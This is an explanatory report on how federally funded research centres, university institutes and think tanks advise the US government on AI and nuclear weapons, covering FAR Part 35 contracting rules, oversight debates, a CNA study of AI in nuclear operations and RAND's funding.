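# How federally funded research centres and think tanks advise the US government on AI and nuclear risk

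## Who advises Washington on AI and nuclear weapons

The United States government takes much of its advice on nuclear weapons from organisations outside the civil service, although it employs its own physicists, intelligence analysts and weapons engineers. Some of these organisations, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, design the warheads, while others, such as the RAND Corporation, mostly write studies. In recent years many of them have started working on artificial intelligence (AI), as have university institutes and Washington think tanks. Part of that work covers both AI and nuclear weapons, including whether software should help an officer interpret a missile warning and whether it could find an enemy's hidden missiles.

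The advisers differ considerably in who funds them and which classified information they may see. Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) have the closest ties to the government.

### Federally funded research and development centres

An FFRDC is a body that a contractor, often a nonprofit or a university, runs under a long-term agreement with a federal agency. The agency that funds the centre, monitors it and answers for it is its sponsor. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for what the government buys, an agency may set up such a centre only for a "special long-term research or development need" that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. The centre gets unusual access to government and company data. In exchange it gives up the right to compete with companies for most federal work. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and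 Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for Congress, counts 41 centres under 12 agencies. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 of them and the Pentagon 10. (The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.)

The arrangement goes back to the Second World War, when the government got radar and an atomic bomb by paying universities and companies to assemble scientists on a scale it had never tried before. Los Alamos dates from that effort. After the war, officials wanted to keep these people, but federal rules on pay and hiring made it hard to recruit scientists into the civil service. Gallo points out that many of those rules do not bind contractors.

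The government had another reason for making the analysts a special kind of contractor. A company that builds bombers has an interest in how many bombers the Air Force buys. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs six of the centres, presents this conflict of interest as the central issue in its primer *FFRDCs*. The centres neither make nor market the systems that the government acquires, so they have less to gain from a particular answer. MITRE is not a neutral source on the merits of FFRDCs, but the early history of RAND supports its argument.

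The Army Air Forces started Project RAND (short for "R and D") in 1946 through a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep civilian scientists working on the future of air warfare. Douglas was also selling aircraft to the service its analysts were advising. In 1948 the project left the company and became an independent nonprofit, the RAND Corporation, which later shaped much of Cold War nuclear strategy. These two beginnings explain most of the confusion about RAND's age. RAND dates its Air Force centre to 1946, MITRE's primer gives 1947, and the Department of Defense's official list, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, gives 1948.

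The Navy's wartime operations research group grew into the Center for Naval Analyses. Lincoln Laboratory, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, developed from the university's wartime radar laboratory. The Institute for Defense Analyses followed in 1956, MITRE's defence centre in 1958 and the Aerospace Corporation in 1961. By MITRE's account, the number of FFRDCs peaked at 74 in 1969. It then fell as companies and agencies built up their own skills and some centres left the system to compete for ordinary contracts.

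The Pentagon sorts its centres into three types, and the rest of the government uses the same scheme:

- Study and analysis centres compare options for policy and strategy, and their product is usually a report or a briefing. RAND's National Defense Research Institute is one.
- Systems engineering and integration centres help an agency to specify a complicated system, choose its design and test whether the parts work together. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center does this. Until 2011 it had "C3I" in its name, for command, control, communications and intelligence, which puts it close to the subject of nuclear command.
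- Research and development laboratories build prototypes and develop new technology. Lincoln Laboratory is an example.

Only 10 of the 41 centres focus on studies and analysis, and they are small. Congress caps the staff time that the Pentagon may use at its ten FFRDCs. Five of those ten are study centres, and they get 1,148 of the 6,053 staff-years on the Department of Defense list, or about 19 per cent. FFRDCs mostly do engineering and laboratory work for the Pentagon.

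The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are also FFRDCs. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists the Department of Energy as their sponsor, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) classes all three as research and development laboratories. The Pentagon accepts only nonprofits, such as RAND, as operators of its centres, but the Department of Energy has no such rule, and a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell runs Sandia.

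| Centre | Type | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project AIR FORCE | Study and analysis | RAND | Air Force |
| National Defense Research Institute | Study and analysis | RAND | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Systems and Analyses Center | Study and analysis | Institute for Defense Analyses | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Center for Naval Analyses | Study and analysis | CNA Corporation | Navy |
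| National Security Engineering Center | Systems engineering | MITRE | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Laboratory | MIT | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Laboratory | Triad National Security | Department of Energy |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Laboratory | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Department of Energy |
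| Sandia National Laboratories | Laboratory | Honeywell subsidiary | Department of Energy |

The types describe what a centre mainly does, but a centre may also do work typical of another type. Livermore has a policy arm, the Center for Global Security Research, which held a workshop in May 2026 on nuclear diplomacy between Washington, Moscow and Beijing. The workshop's reading list, *Annotated Bibliography* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), starts with questions that any think tank might ask, such as what the three governments would want to talk about. A weapons laboratory can therefore produce diplomatic arguments, and "an FFRDC study" may cover anything from warhead physics to arms control.

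### RAND and the four centres it runs

RAND is the adviser newcomers are most likely to have heard of, and the easiest to misunderstand. It is a nonprofit with over a thousand researchers and a graduate school, and its clients include federal agencies, state governments, allied governments, companies and foundations. Only four parts of it are FFRDCs: Project AIR FORCE; the Arroyo Center, which serves the Army; the National Defense Research Institute, which serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense and much of the rest of the Pentagon; and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which serves the Department of Homeland Security.

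A single RAND division can work both inside and outside an FFRDC. The National Security Research Division operates the National Defense Research Institute, which is an FFRDC. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the division also works outside the FFRDC for the State Department, intelligence agencies beyond the Pentagon, allied defence organisations and foundations. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda that is plainly of interest to the Pentagon. RAND lists it among the division's publications, but the listing doesn't show who paid for it, because the division could have produced it for either kind of client.

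Much of RAND's AI work sits in another division, Global and Emerging Risks, which is not an FFRDC. It contains the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work). RAND states that much of the first centre's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", meaning foundations or private individuals. RAND's showcase for that centre, *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, features a September 2026 paper on American strategy towards superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability.

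A newspaper's statement that "RAND, which advises the Pentagon" has reached some conclusion about AI may be accurate but still wrongly suggest that the Pentagon asked for the research. Someone who judges RAND by its public website will probably make the opposite mistake, seeing too little of the sponsored work and overestimating the donor-funded share. Air Force staff can log in to a portal with drafts and informal papers from Project AIR FORCE that RAND has not published or the government has not cleared for release.

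### Universities and think tanks

University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) are the organizations most similar to FFRDCs. They also have a long-term relationship with a sponsor, but they must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for contracts. All 15 have sponsors within the Pentagon. The National Strategic Research Institute at the University of Nebraska, founded in 2012, has the most obvious nuclear connection. Its sponsor is US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces. The distinction between UARCs and FFRDCs is partly administrative. For example, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University used to be an FFRDC and is now a UARC.

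Ordinary university centres have no sponsoring agency. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and its Institute for Human-Centered AI rely mainly on grants and gifts. Their researchers choose most of their own questions, within what donors will pay for, and publish openly. They lack the special access to government data that comes with FFRDC status. The parent university may still help run an FFRDC. The University of California, which includes Berkeley, is a partner in the company that runs Los Alamos.

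Independent think tanks belong neither to a university nor to the FFRDC system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cover defence policy broadly, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) concentrates on nuclear and biological dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has promoted CATALINK, a concept for a crisis line between leaders that would keep working when ordinary communications fail. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also commented on how FFRDCs are run. In 2013 it joined the liberal Center for American Progress and a technology policy group in a report that, according to Gallo, accused the Department of Energy of excessive oversight of its laboratories.

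The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which Manhattan Project scientists founded in November 1945, has the oldest connection to the bomb. In February 2026 it brought more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy to a roundtable in Washington on AI and nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, was FAS's partner and donor. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and presents policy options. It is useful as a record of what a selected group of experts thought, but it cannot settle technical disputes.

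People move easily between these categories and often write together. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) contributed *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* to a RAND series whose editors included Joel Predd, the head of RAND's AGI centre, and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. An author's employer is a clue, though sometimes a weak one, to who funded a study and what secret information it drew on.

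### What Washington wants to know

Most advice on AI and nuclear weapons addresses one of four questions. Each requires different expertise and evidence, so a report commissioned without separating them is likely to be useless.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Public discussion of AI in NC3 tends to focus on machines that launch missiles by themselves. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have that authority, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Such a pledge, known as a human-control commitment, leaves most of the practical choices open. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups: weapons research,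 monitoring and early warning, decision support, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Automated launch is the most extreme case in the last group. Participants also said that parts of NC3 already use AI.

In early warning, satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile launch, and software that combines their signals could help an officer recognise a harmless rocket test. The same software could also make a sensor fault look convincingly like an attack, and the officer would have only minutes to question it. Maintenance software that predicts when a cooling pump will fail carries no comparable risk of starting a war. One panellist at the roundtable worried particularly about speed, because slow human channels give both sides time to step back. If this is right, an accurate AI tool can still do harm by leading a government to allow less time for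 a decision, and accuracy tests alone would not detect that harm.

*Can AI find the weapons that are supposed to survive an attack?* A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Several nuclear powers depend on hiding their missiles, on submarines or mobile trucks, so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them first. This supports strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or rush to build up its forces.

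If an AI system could sift satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals fast enough to follow most of a rival's missile trucks, the rival would have to consider firing early in a crisis, before an attack could reach the trucks. The Federation of American Scientists warns of this pressure to use weapons or lose them. Suspicion is enough to create it, because a government that wrongly believes its trucks are visible may behave much like one whose trucks are.

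A serious counterargument is that an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find nearly all of its opponent's nuclear forces at about the same time, since a single missed submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy a long list of cities. Better tracking of trucks falls far short of that. How far AI closes the gap depends on sensor performance and patrol patterns, which are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. Analysts at an FFRDC may be able to see some of this data. A think tank can analyse the problem carefully in public, but it has to guess at numbers that could decide the answer.

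Drawing on five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterrence, Hersman and colleagues warn that AI could enable more sophisticated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities for states and non-state groups. They set out a research agenda, which is not evidence that AI has already helped anyone towards a nuclear weapon.

An AI model might help a government that has civilian reactors and competent engineers but no experience of weapons. It could explain published physics to the government's staff or catch mistakes in their calculations, but it could not supply enriched uranium or plutonium. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, writes in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood before the first test that protecting any single "secret" would not stop the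 spread of the bomb, and that control has since concentrated on the material. Design and manufacture are still hard, so help with them could matter. Advisers have to say which obstacle AI lowers and for whom, because a terrorist group with no material is in a very different position from a state that can make its own. The weapons laboratories have an advantage on this question, because only someone who knows a weapon design can recognise when a model has revealed part of it.

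Many writers have considered whether the nuclear age shows how to govern AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering as models. He suggests that international control of the nuclear kind may suit AI that threatens broad harm, needs large resources and relies on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that poses minimal risk, he considers the Internet a better model.

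The dispute is mostly about that last condition. A treaty could, for example, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, much as governments now account for nuclear material. Panda thinks this comparison soon fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency can state what amount of uranium or plutonium is significant, but nobody can confidently do the same for computing power, because the danger of an AI system also depends on its data, training methods and design. Private firms also make and own the chips, whereas states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes. Several participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable objected on similar grounds to the frequent calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, because the US government built the bomb but is not the main builder of AI.

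This doesn't contradict Vermeer, who never claimed that all AI meets his conditions. But it does mean that an adviser who recommends a nuclear-style agency should explain what its inspectors would count. Panda thinks some more modest lessons transfer better, such as vetting the people who work with dangerous systems and studying how organisations fail as well as how machines do. In his reading, the Cuban Missile Crisis was dangerous largely because of misperception and poor communication. He also cautions that specialists still disagree about what the lessons of the nuclear age are after eighty-one years, a caution that applies to his own list as much as to anyone else's.

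## Commissioning a study: contracts, access and the choice of adviser

Suppose a Pentagon office wants to know whether software should summarise missile warnings for the officers who brief the president. The office must first choose an adviser and find a lawful way to pay for the study. Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contains the rules for using an FFRDC. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, published a shorter version of that part in 2025 under the title *FAR Overhaul*, and Pentagon contracting officers have used it since 1 February 2026.

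### From the need to the contract

An agency that wants a new FFRDC must verify that existing sources cannot meet its needs, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and ask for comments, tell the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and get the approval of the agency's head. The government must also have its own staff who can judge the centre's work objectively. A better adviser is little help to an office that cannot tell a good analysis of machine learning from a bad one.

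An office with a question about AI and nuclear weapons will almost always turn to an existing centre rather than set up a new one. The military departments must report to Congress and wait 60 days before they spend defence money on running a centre that did not exist before June 1986. Gallo found in the 2021 edition of the overview for Congress that lawmakers had also used the defence appropriations bill every year since 1993 to bar the Pentagon from setting up new centres. The test for using an existing centre is looser, because the work has to match only one of its purpose, mission, general scope of effort or special competency. A study of warning software could therefore plausibly go to RAND, the Institute for Defense Analyses or MITRE.

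What the office gains is the centre's special access, which covers sensitive and proprietary data as well as government employees and facilities. For the warning study, analysts would want the Air Force's record of past false alarms and the test results of the company that wrote the software, which that company would hardly show to a rival. (The FAR does not replace security clearances, so each analyst still needs one to see classified material.)

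In return the centre must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. These rules do not oblige it to show its drafts or accounts to the public. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, the memorandum that brought the new text into use there, also bars the department from funding one of its centres if a trustee sits on the board of a profit-making company with a Pentagon contract, unless the department has approved the centre's conflict-of-interest policy. So a trustee of a centre with an approved policy can sit on the board of an AI company that sells to the Pentagon.

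An analyst who has seen a company's test results would have a large advantage in bidding against it, so a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) may not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. It also may not bid against other organisations for federal contracts, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. The ban covers only the centre itself, so RAND, MITRE and the CNA Corporation can all bid through divisions that are not FFRDCs. Three Pentagon laboratories are also exempt for programmes that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer: Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

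The general rules become specific in the sponsoring agreement. Either the agreement or the agency's own policies must cover:

- the centre's purpose;
- how the relationship would end, including who would own the assets;
- how the centre identifies and spends its retained earnings;
- the ban on competing for federal contracts;
- whether the centre may work for anyone other than its sponsor and, if so, for whom and by what procedure.

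The agreement lasts at most five years. After a review, the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals.

Another agency can use the centre if the sponsor allows it, though the paperwork is considerable for a small office with one question. The agency must give the sponsor documents about competition with domestic private industry and, where necessary, a written finding under the Economy Act, a law that lets one agency buy services through another. If it contracts with the centre directly, it is also responsible for following the FAR's competition rules.

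Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the work, whether other sources could do it, how well the centre performs and whether its managers control costs. Performance includes objectivity and independence as well as speed and expertise. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. This process has an obvious weakness, because the centre most needs independence from the agency that is judging it. A sponsor that wants to leave must give the other agencies that use the centre a chance to take over as sponsor. If none does, the centre must wind down.

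### What the 2025 overhaul changed

The older rules are in section 35.017 and its subsections, and the new ones are in subpart 35.4. The law firm Schwabe compared the two versions in *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) and marked 828 changes across all of Part 35. Many only shorten the prose, but a few matter to anyone commissioning or auditing a study.

The most obvious change is to the bar on competition. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, it was "not the Government's intent" that a centre should use its privileged access to compete, but now a centre must not do so. Most centres will probably notice little difference, because *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* already required agencies to prohibit their centres from competing for federal contracts.

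A deletion may matter more. Under the older rules, a sponsor that let another agency use its centre was responsible for keeping that work within the centre's purpose. The new text still confines the work to that purpose, but it no longer makes the sponsor responsible for ensuring this. The overhaul also dropped profit-making organisations from the list of example outside clients. Because the old and new lists give only examples, a sponsor could presumably still let its centre work for an AI company, though a cautious contracting officer might now hesitate.

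The overhaul also removed the advice on writing a work statement, the part of a contract that describes the work. The older text warned contracting officers not to mix wording for contracts that buy a period of expert effort and a report with wording for contracts that buy a finished product. Under another rule, researchers at universities and nonprofits had primary responsibility for loosely defined research, but needed the contracting officer's approval to change its subject, objectives or method. An office can still write such terms into a contract, but it must now come up with them without that guidance.

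The version of these rules that applies depends on the agency. The codified regulation still contained section 35.017 in June 2026, but Pentagon officers have to use the new text in its place until the Department of Defense rescinds its memorandum or the FAR absorbs the change. Other agencies have adopted parts of the overhaul through similar interim orders, known as class deviations, so a civilian office should ask its own contracting staff which text applies. The FAR Council is now making the overhaul permanent. It released its first proposed rules on 23 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026), and Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports proposals for twenty parts of the regulation.

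### The yearly ceiling on staff-years

Congress limits how much work the Pentagon's centres may do for the department each year, so a Pentagon office can satisfy every rule in Part 35 and still not get its study. The limit is measured in staff-years of technical effort, each roughly one analyst or engineer working for a year. The Pentagon divides the total among its centres, and the limit on staff time in effect limits spending too.

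The five study centres on the Department of Defense's list have 1,148 staff-years between them, an average of about 230 each. A team of four working for six months uses two staff-years, less than 1 per cent of the average centre's share. One study of AI in missile warning would therefore use little of the available staff time, but it has to compete with everything else that the services and the Secretary's office want to know.

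Supporters of the ceiling think that scarcity makes offices set priorities and keeps the centres to appropriate work. But in 2018, Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that demand was significantly greater than the limit and that they had to defer work to later years. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, was concerned in 2016 that it could not tell how rigorously the staff-years were divided up. Gallo reports both complaints, and they are compatible, since a limit can be too tight overall and still leave some centres with more staff-years than they need.

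The ceiling does not cover work that the Pentagon's centres do for other agencies. The State Department could therefore commission a study from a centre that had used up its Pentagon staff-years, if the sponsor agreed and the centre had analysts free.

### Oversight, mission creep and contracts without competition

Members of Congress have complained about FFRDCs for decades, and much of the evidence concerns the Department of Energy's laboratories. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee described the financial controls on FFRDCs as an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" that had let contractors waste millions of dollars. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. GAO has treated the department's contract management as a high risk for waste and fraud since the early 1990s. It narrowed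 that warning in 2013, but still includes major contracts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that manages the three weapons laboratories.

GAO's 2019 review examined the department's evaluations of its contractors for 2016 and found that they contained less information about cost than about technical performance. The cost information often lacked detail and applied only to particular activities, so officials could not use it to judge a contractor's overall cost performance when deciding whether to extend a contract.

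Since 2002, the Department of Energy has checked fewer individual transactions and relied more on the management systems through which the laboratories monitor themselves. The National Academy of Public Administration urged caution in 2013, because some of these systems were less mature than others and the department needed to verify that they caught problems early. Other critics think the department supervises too much. In a 2013 report, the Heritage Foundation and others complained that hundreds of federal employees at site offices were double-checking routine decisions, which delayed them and made them more expensive. Both criticisms could be right, because an agency can check small purchases obsessively and still not know whether a laboratory is good value.

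Mission creep occurs when a centre takes on new fields or clients until its work no longer fits its special purpose. An Energy Department task force warned in 1995 that the laboratories should not expand into areas that universities, companies or other parts of government already handled well. The department requires an in-depth review when outside work at its Office of Science laboratories passes a threshold. However, GAO found in 2013 that the department did not consistently follow its own requirements for approving outside projects, recovering their costs and reviewing the programme. The Pentagon's main safeguard is the staff-year ceiling, which does not limit work for outside clients. The Defense Business Board therefore wanted independent experts to review each Pentagon centre's mission and work every seven to ten years.

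AI makes this complaint harder to judge. A weapons laboratory is plainly working within its specialty when it tests whether a chatbot can leak warhead design information. If it wrote about AI and the labour market, its sponsor would struggle to explain why a university could not do the work.

The third complaint is that FFRDCs face too little competition. Federal law exempts them from the usual requirement for open bidding, and some contractors have kept their centres for generations, as RAND has with Project AIR FORCE. A commission on the Energy Department's laboratories argued in 2003 that competition imposes discipline that oversight alone cannot. For more than a decade, until 2009, Congress required the department to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the Secretary granted a waiver.

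The department estimates that a competition takes about 18 months and costs each bidder $3 million to $5 million, and it says that in most cases the new contractors did no better than the old ones. It has an interest in saying so, since competitions burden its staff, but the replacement of the Los Alamos contractor in 2018 gives its view some support. The department ran that competition because of safety problems and other concerns, and the winning partnership included the University of California, which had also been part of the previous team.

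The Pentagon continued to award its FFRDC contracts without competition. GAO noted in 2008 that the Pentagon had responded to criticism with more detailed reviews before each renewal. In 2019 GAO found that all five of the Pentagon's study centres had conflict-of-interest policies that complied with the rules, though this does not prove that the centres followed their policies.

The Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members would win some of the work, is the most vocal advocate of more competition. It says that companies now match or beat FFRDCs at systems engineering. That may be true, and the Defense Business Board agreed that companies can provide most of the technical services that only FFRDCs could once offer. The Board also saw good reasons to keep using FFRDCs, including the need to avoid conflicts of interest and to give advisers access to confidential company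 data. Both reasons apply strongly to the study of missile-warning software, because a company with the right skills may well be selling something similar.

### Comparing the advisers

An office doesn't have to use an FFRDC. Part 35 allows it to send a request for proposals to technically qualified organisations, or to publish a broad agency announcement, which describes an area of research and invites different approaches. Experts then review each proposal on its merits instead of ranking it against the others. A contract is appropriate only if the government mainly wants the result for its own use. If the main aim is to support research for some other public purpose, the office should use a grant or cooperative agreement. These are the usual routes to a university centre or think tank.

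| Adviser | Access to secrets | Speed | Cost to the agency | Freedom to publish | Freedom to pick the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC study centre | Wide, including company data | Quick for its sponsor, if staff-years remain | No bidding, so the sponsor must check that costs are reasonable | Limited by government clearance | Low |
| Weapons laboratory | Wide, including warhead design | Quick for its sponsor, slower for outside clients | Outside clients cover the laboratory's costs | Low on weapons, higher on policy | Low, except in policy arms |
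| UARC | Sensitive data through its sponsor | Fewer approvals than an FFRDC | Core funding without bidding | Depends on the contract | Moderate |
| University centre | Mostly public data | Slow if the agency runs a competition, quick if the research already exists | Nothing if a donor pays | High | High, within what donors fund |
| Independent think tank | Mostly public data, though some staff may hold clearances | As for a university centre | Nothing if a donor pays | High | High, within what donors fund |

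These ratings are rough, and individual contracts will differ. The cost column describes how an agency pays, because neither the FAR nor Gallo's overview gives prices for comparable studies at each kind of adviser. The difference in speed between an FFRDC and a UARC has a firmer basis, because the Pentagon must approve all FFRDC work before it goes on contract, while the service or agency that sponsors a UARC supervises it directly.

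An office commissioning a study should usually choose its adviser based on whether the work requires access to classified information. Access matters most when the answer depends on secret figures, such as how often a particular radar has raised false alarms. A security clearance adds much less if the office wants to know what Russian and Chinese officers have published about AI, and a university centre can publish its translations for others to check. The office should also consider who needs to believe the result. A classified study may persuade the general who commissioned it, but it is not much use in a negotiation with allies who cannot read it.

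Freedom to pick the question also matters because an agency can only commission work on problems it has already noticed. Donor-funded researchers can raise a problem that no office has thought about, or one that an office would rather avoid. But they can also spend years on questions that no official needs to answer. A sensible agency would read their work before drafting its own question, since this takes little effort and may show that it does not need a new study.

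### The State Department's commission to CNA

In about 2021, the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance chose CNA, the nonprofit that runs the Navy's Center for Naval Analyses, to study how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) had three questions to answer in the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*: how the United States, Russia and China used AI in their nuclear operations; how their AI-enabled forces might interact in a crisis or war around 2035, and whether that would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war; and what the US government could do about it.

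The team reviewed the literature, then searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and built a table of what each country had done so far. It used this table to project a "notional" order of battle for 2035, a list of the AI-enabled nuclear forces each country might plausibly have by then. Experts from universities, think tanks and government used the table and the projection in two day-long workshops to work out how different uses of AI could affect a future conflict. Finally, the team combined the experts' ideas with existing research on deterrence and escalation.

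The amount of evidence varies widely among the three countries. The United States began automating parts of its nuclear operations in the late 1950s, when it used a computer network to combine radar tracks and direct the defence against Soviet bombers. American officials spoke fairly openly about military AI but were cautious about its nuclear uses. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

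Russian military writers insisted on keeping humans involved, but questions remained about Perimetr, a retaliatory system that reportedly allows some automated operation. The writers also worried that better American sensors and missile defences would make Russia's second-strike capability vulnerable. The team found very little in authoritative sources about AI in China's nuclear operations. It judged that Beijing would probably at least consider a wide range of uses, because it is enthusiastic about AI and fears falling behind. The inference is reasonable but rests on much less evidence than the account of the United States.

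McDonnell and colleagues defined nuclear risk in two ways. The first was escalation, whether by accident, unauthorised use or a leader's decision. The second was mission failure, meaning a failed attempt to use nuclear weapons. They reasoned that mission failure should concern an arms control bureau because a failed attack would reveal both extreme hostility and weakness, giving the intended victim a strong reason to strike before the attacker could try again.

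They then traced how AI could make each outcome more likely. One danger was technical faults, such as warning software classifying a broken communications link as an attack. Another was training data, most of which come from peacetime because wars and crises are rare. A system might learn that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. It might then fail to identify the same cyberattack as a possible step towards de-escalation in a war that had already killed thousands of people.

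Other dangers came from the people using the software. A leader might ask whether an enemy attack was "likely", and a system that defined the word as more than 50 per cent might answer yes. If the leader understood it as closer to certain, the answer could push them towards war even though the software had worked as designed. Staff who relied on AI for years could also lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Because the quality of another country's software is hard to observe, leaders might misjudge the military balance and attack in the false belief that they were stronger.

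The study described benefits as well as dangers. AI could improve the security of the weapons, help forces survive an attack, and identify routine exercises that an opponent might misread. It could also give leaders more time to think by processing warnings and orders faster. The team estimated that a missile attack between the major powers would come with roughly 30 minutes' warning, of which carrying out an order would take 5 to 15. But the team also listed the loss of decision time among the dangers, because if all sides speed up, each may feel forced to act sooner.

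Five further uses of AI, including missile defence and better conventional weapons, could raise or lower the risk. For example, AI-guided conventional missiles might destroy mobile launchers that an attacker could otherwise hit only with a nuclear barrage. The attacker would then not need nuclear weapons, but the attack might drive the victim to use its own. The team could not say whether AI's overall effect would be good or bad.

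Its recommendations fell into three groups. The government should reduce the risks of AI in nuclear operations through internal risk management, talks with allies and competitors, and agreements among nuclear powers. It should work on the problems that nuclear uses share with other military uses. It should also support basic research on topics such as how people come to trust AI and how several AI systems behave together. These recommendations are sensible but thin. They take up less than two pages and do not rank the dangers or assign tasks to particular offices, so an official would have needed to do further work before acting on them. The analysis of mechanisms is much stronger, although it describes things that *could* happen and gives no estimate of how probable they are.

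It is not clear whether CNA did the work inside its FFRDC. The report's opening pages give a State Department contract number and name the CNA Corporation and one of its divisions, but they do not mention the Center for Naval Analyses or its Navy sponsor. The law would have allowed the centre to accept the State Department as an outside client with the Navy's permission, or another part of the corporation to take the contract. The difference matters less than usual because the public report relies on open sources and workshops, so a university centre with the right language skills and nuclear expertise could have attempted something similar.

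The official reporting period ran from October 2021 to February 2022, but CNA did not release the report until April 2023, a long delay in a field that changes as fast as AI. The notes cite a Pentagon announcement from January 2023, so the team was still revising the report almost a year after the reporting period ended.

Parts of the study have aged. The team described the AI of its day as "narrow and brittle" and noted that researchers hoped to change this. General-purpose models have since made "narrow" a poor description. The team also set aside nuclear proliferation and terrorism because it thought AI affected them only indirectly. By 2026, Hersman and colleagues at RAND were treating AI's help to states and non-state groups as a central research subject.

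Diplomacy moved in the direction CNA had recommended on at least one point. The United States and Russia had halted their strategic stability talks before the study came out, but Presidents Biden and Xi made their human-control commitment in late 2024. The timing does not show that the study contributed to this commitment, since other researchers had proposed much the same thing earlier. In February 2026, the experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable were still debating which uses of AI in nuclear operations were acceptable.

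## Who pays for the work

The funder of CNA's study of AI in nuclear operations is easy to identify, but the money behind most studies is harder to trace. An adviser may combine contracts from several agencies with foundation grants and private gifts, and may spend part of the total on questions none of its funders asked. RAND is a good example because it publishes audited accounts and a list of its larger funders.

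### RAND's income in the 2025 financial year

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the financial year that ended in September 2025 and breaks it down by source.

| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17% |
| Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
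| Department of the Air Force | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 4% |
| **All federal agencies** | **334.2** | **71%** |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 13% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 7% |
| **Contributions and foundations** | **91.4** | **19%** |
| State and local governments, foreign governments, other nonprofits, universities, companies and other | 44.1 | 9% |
| **Total** | **469.7** | |

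The federal total is 82.1 + 72.6 + 58.3 + 55.7 + 47.1 + 18.4 = 334.2, and 334.2 ÷ 469.7 is about 71 per cent. For contributions and foundations the sum is 59.2 + 32.2 = 91.4, or about 19 per cent. (The shares in the table are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

Much of the federal money is unrelated to defence. The health department pays RAND more than the Air Force does. The three funding lines that include Pentagon money come to $184.9 million, or 39 per cent of the total. That figure is slightly too high for the Pentagon alone because the top line also includes other national security agencies. Companies pay $2.9 million, less than 1 per cent.

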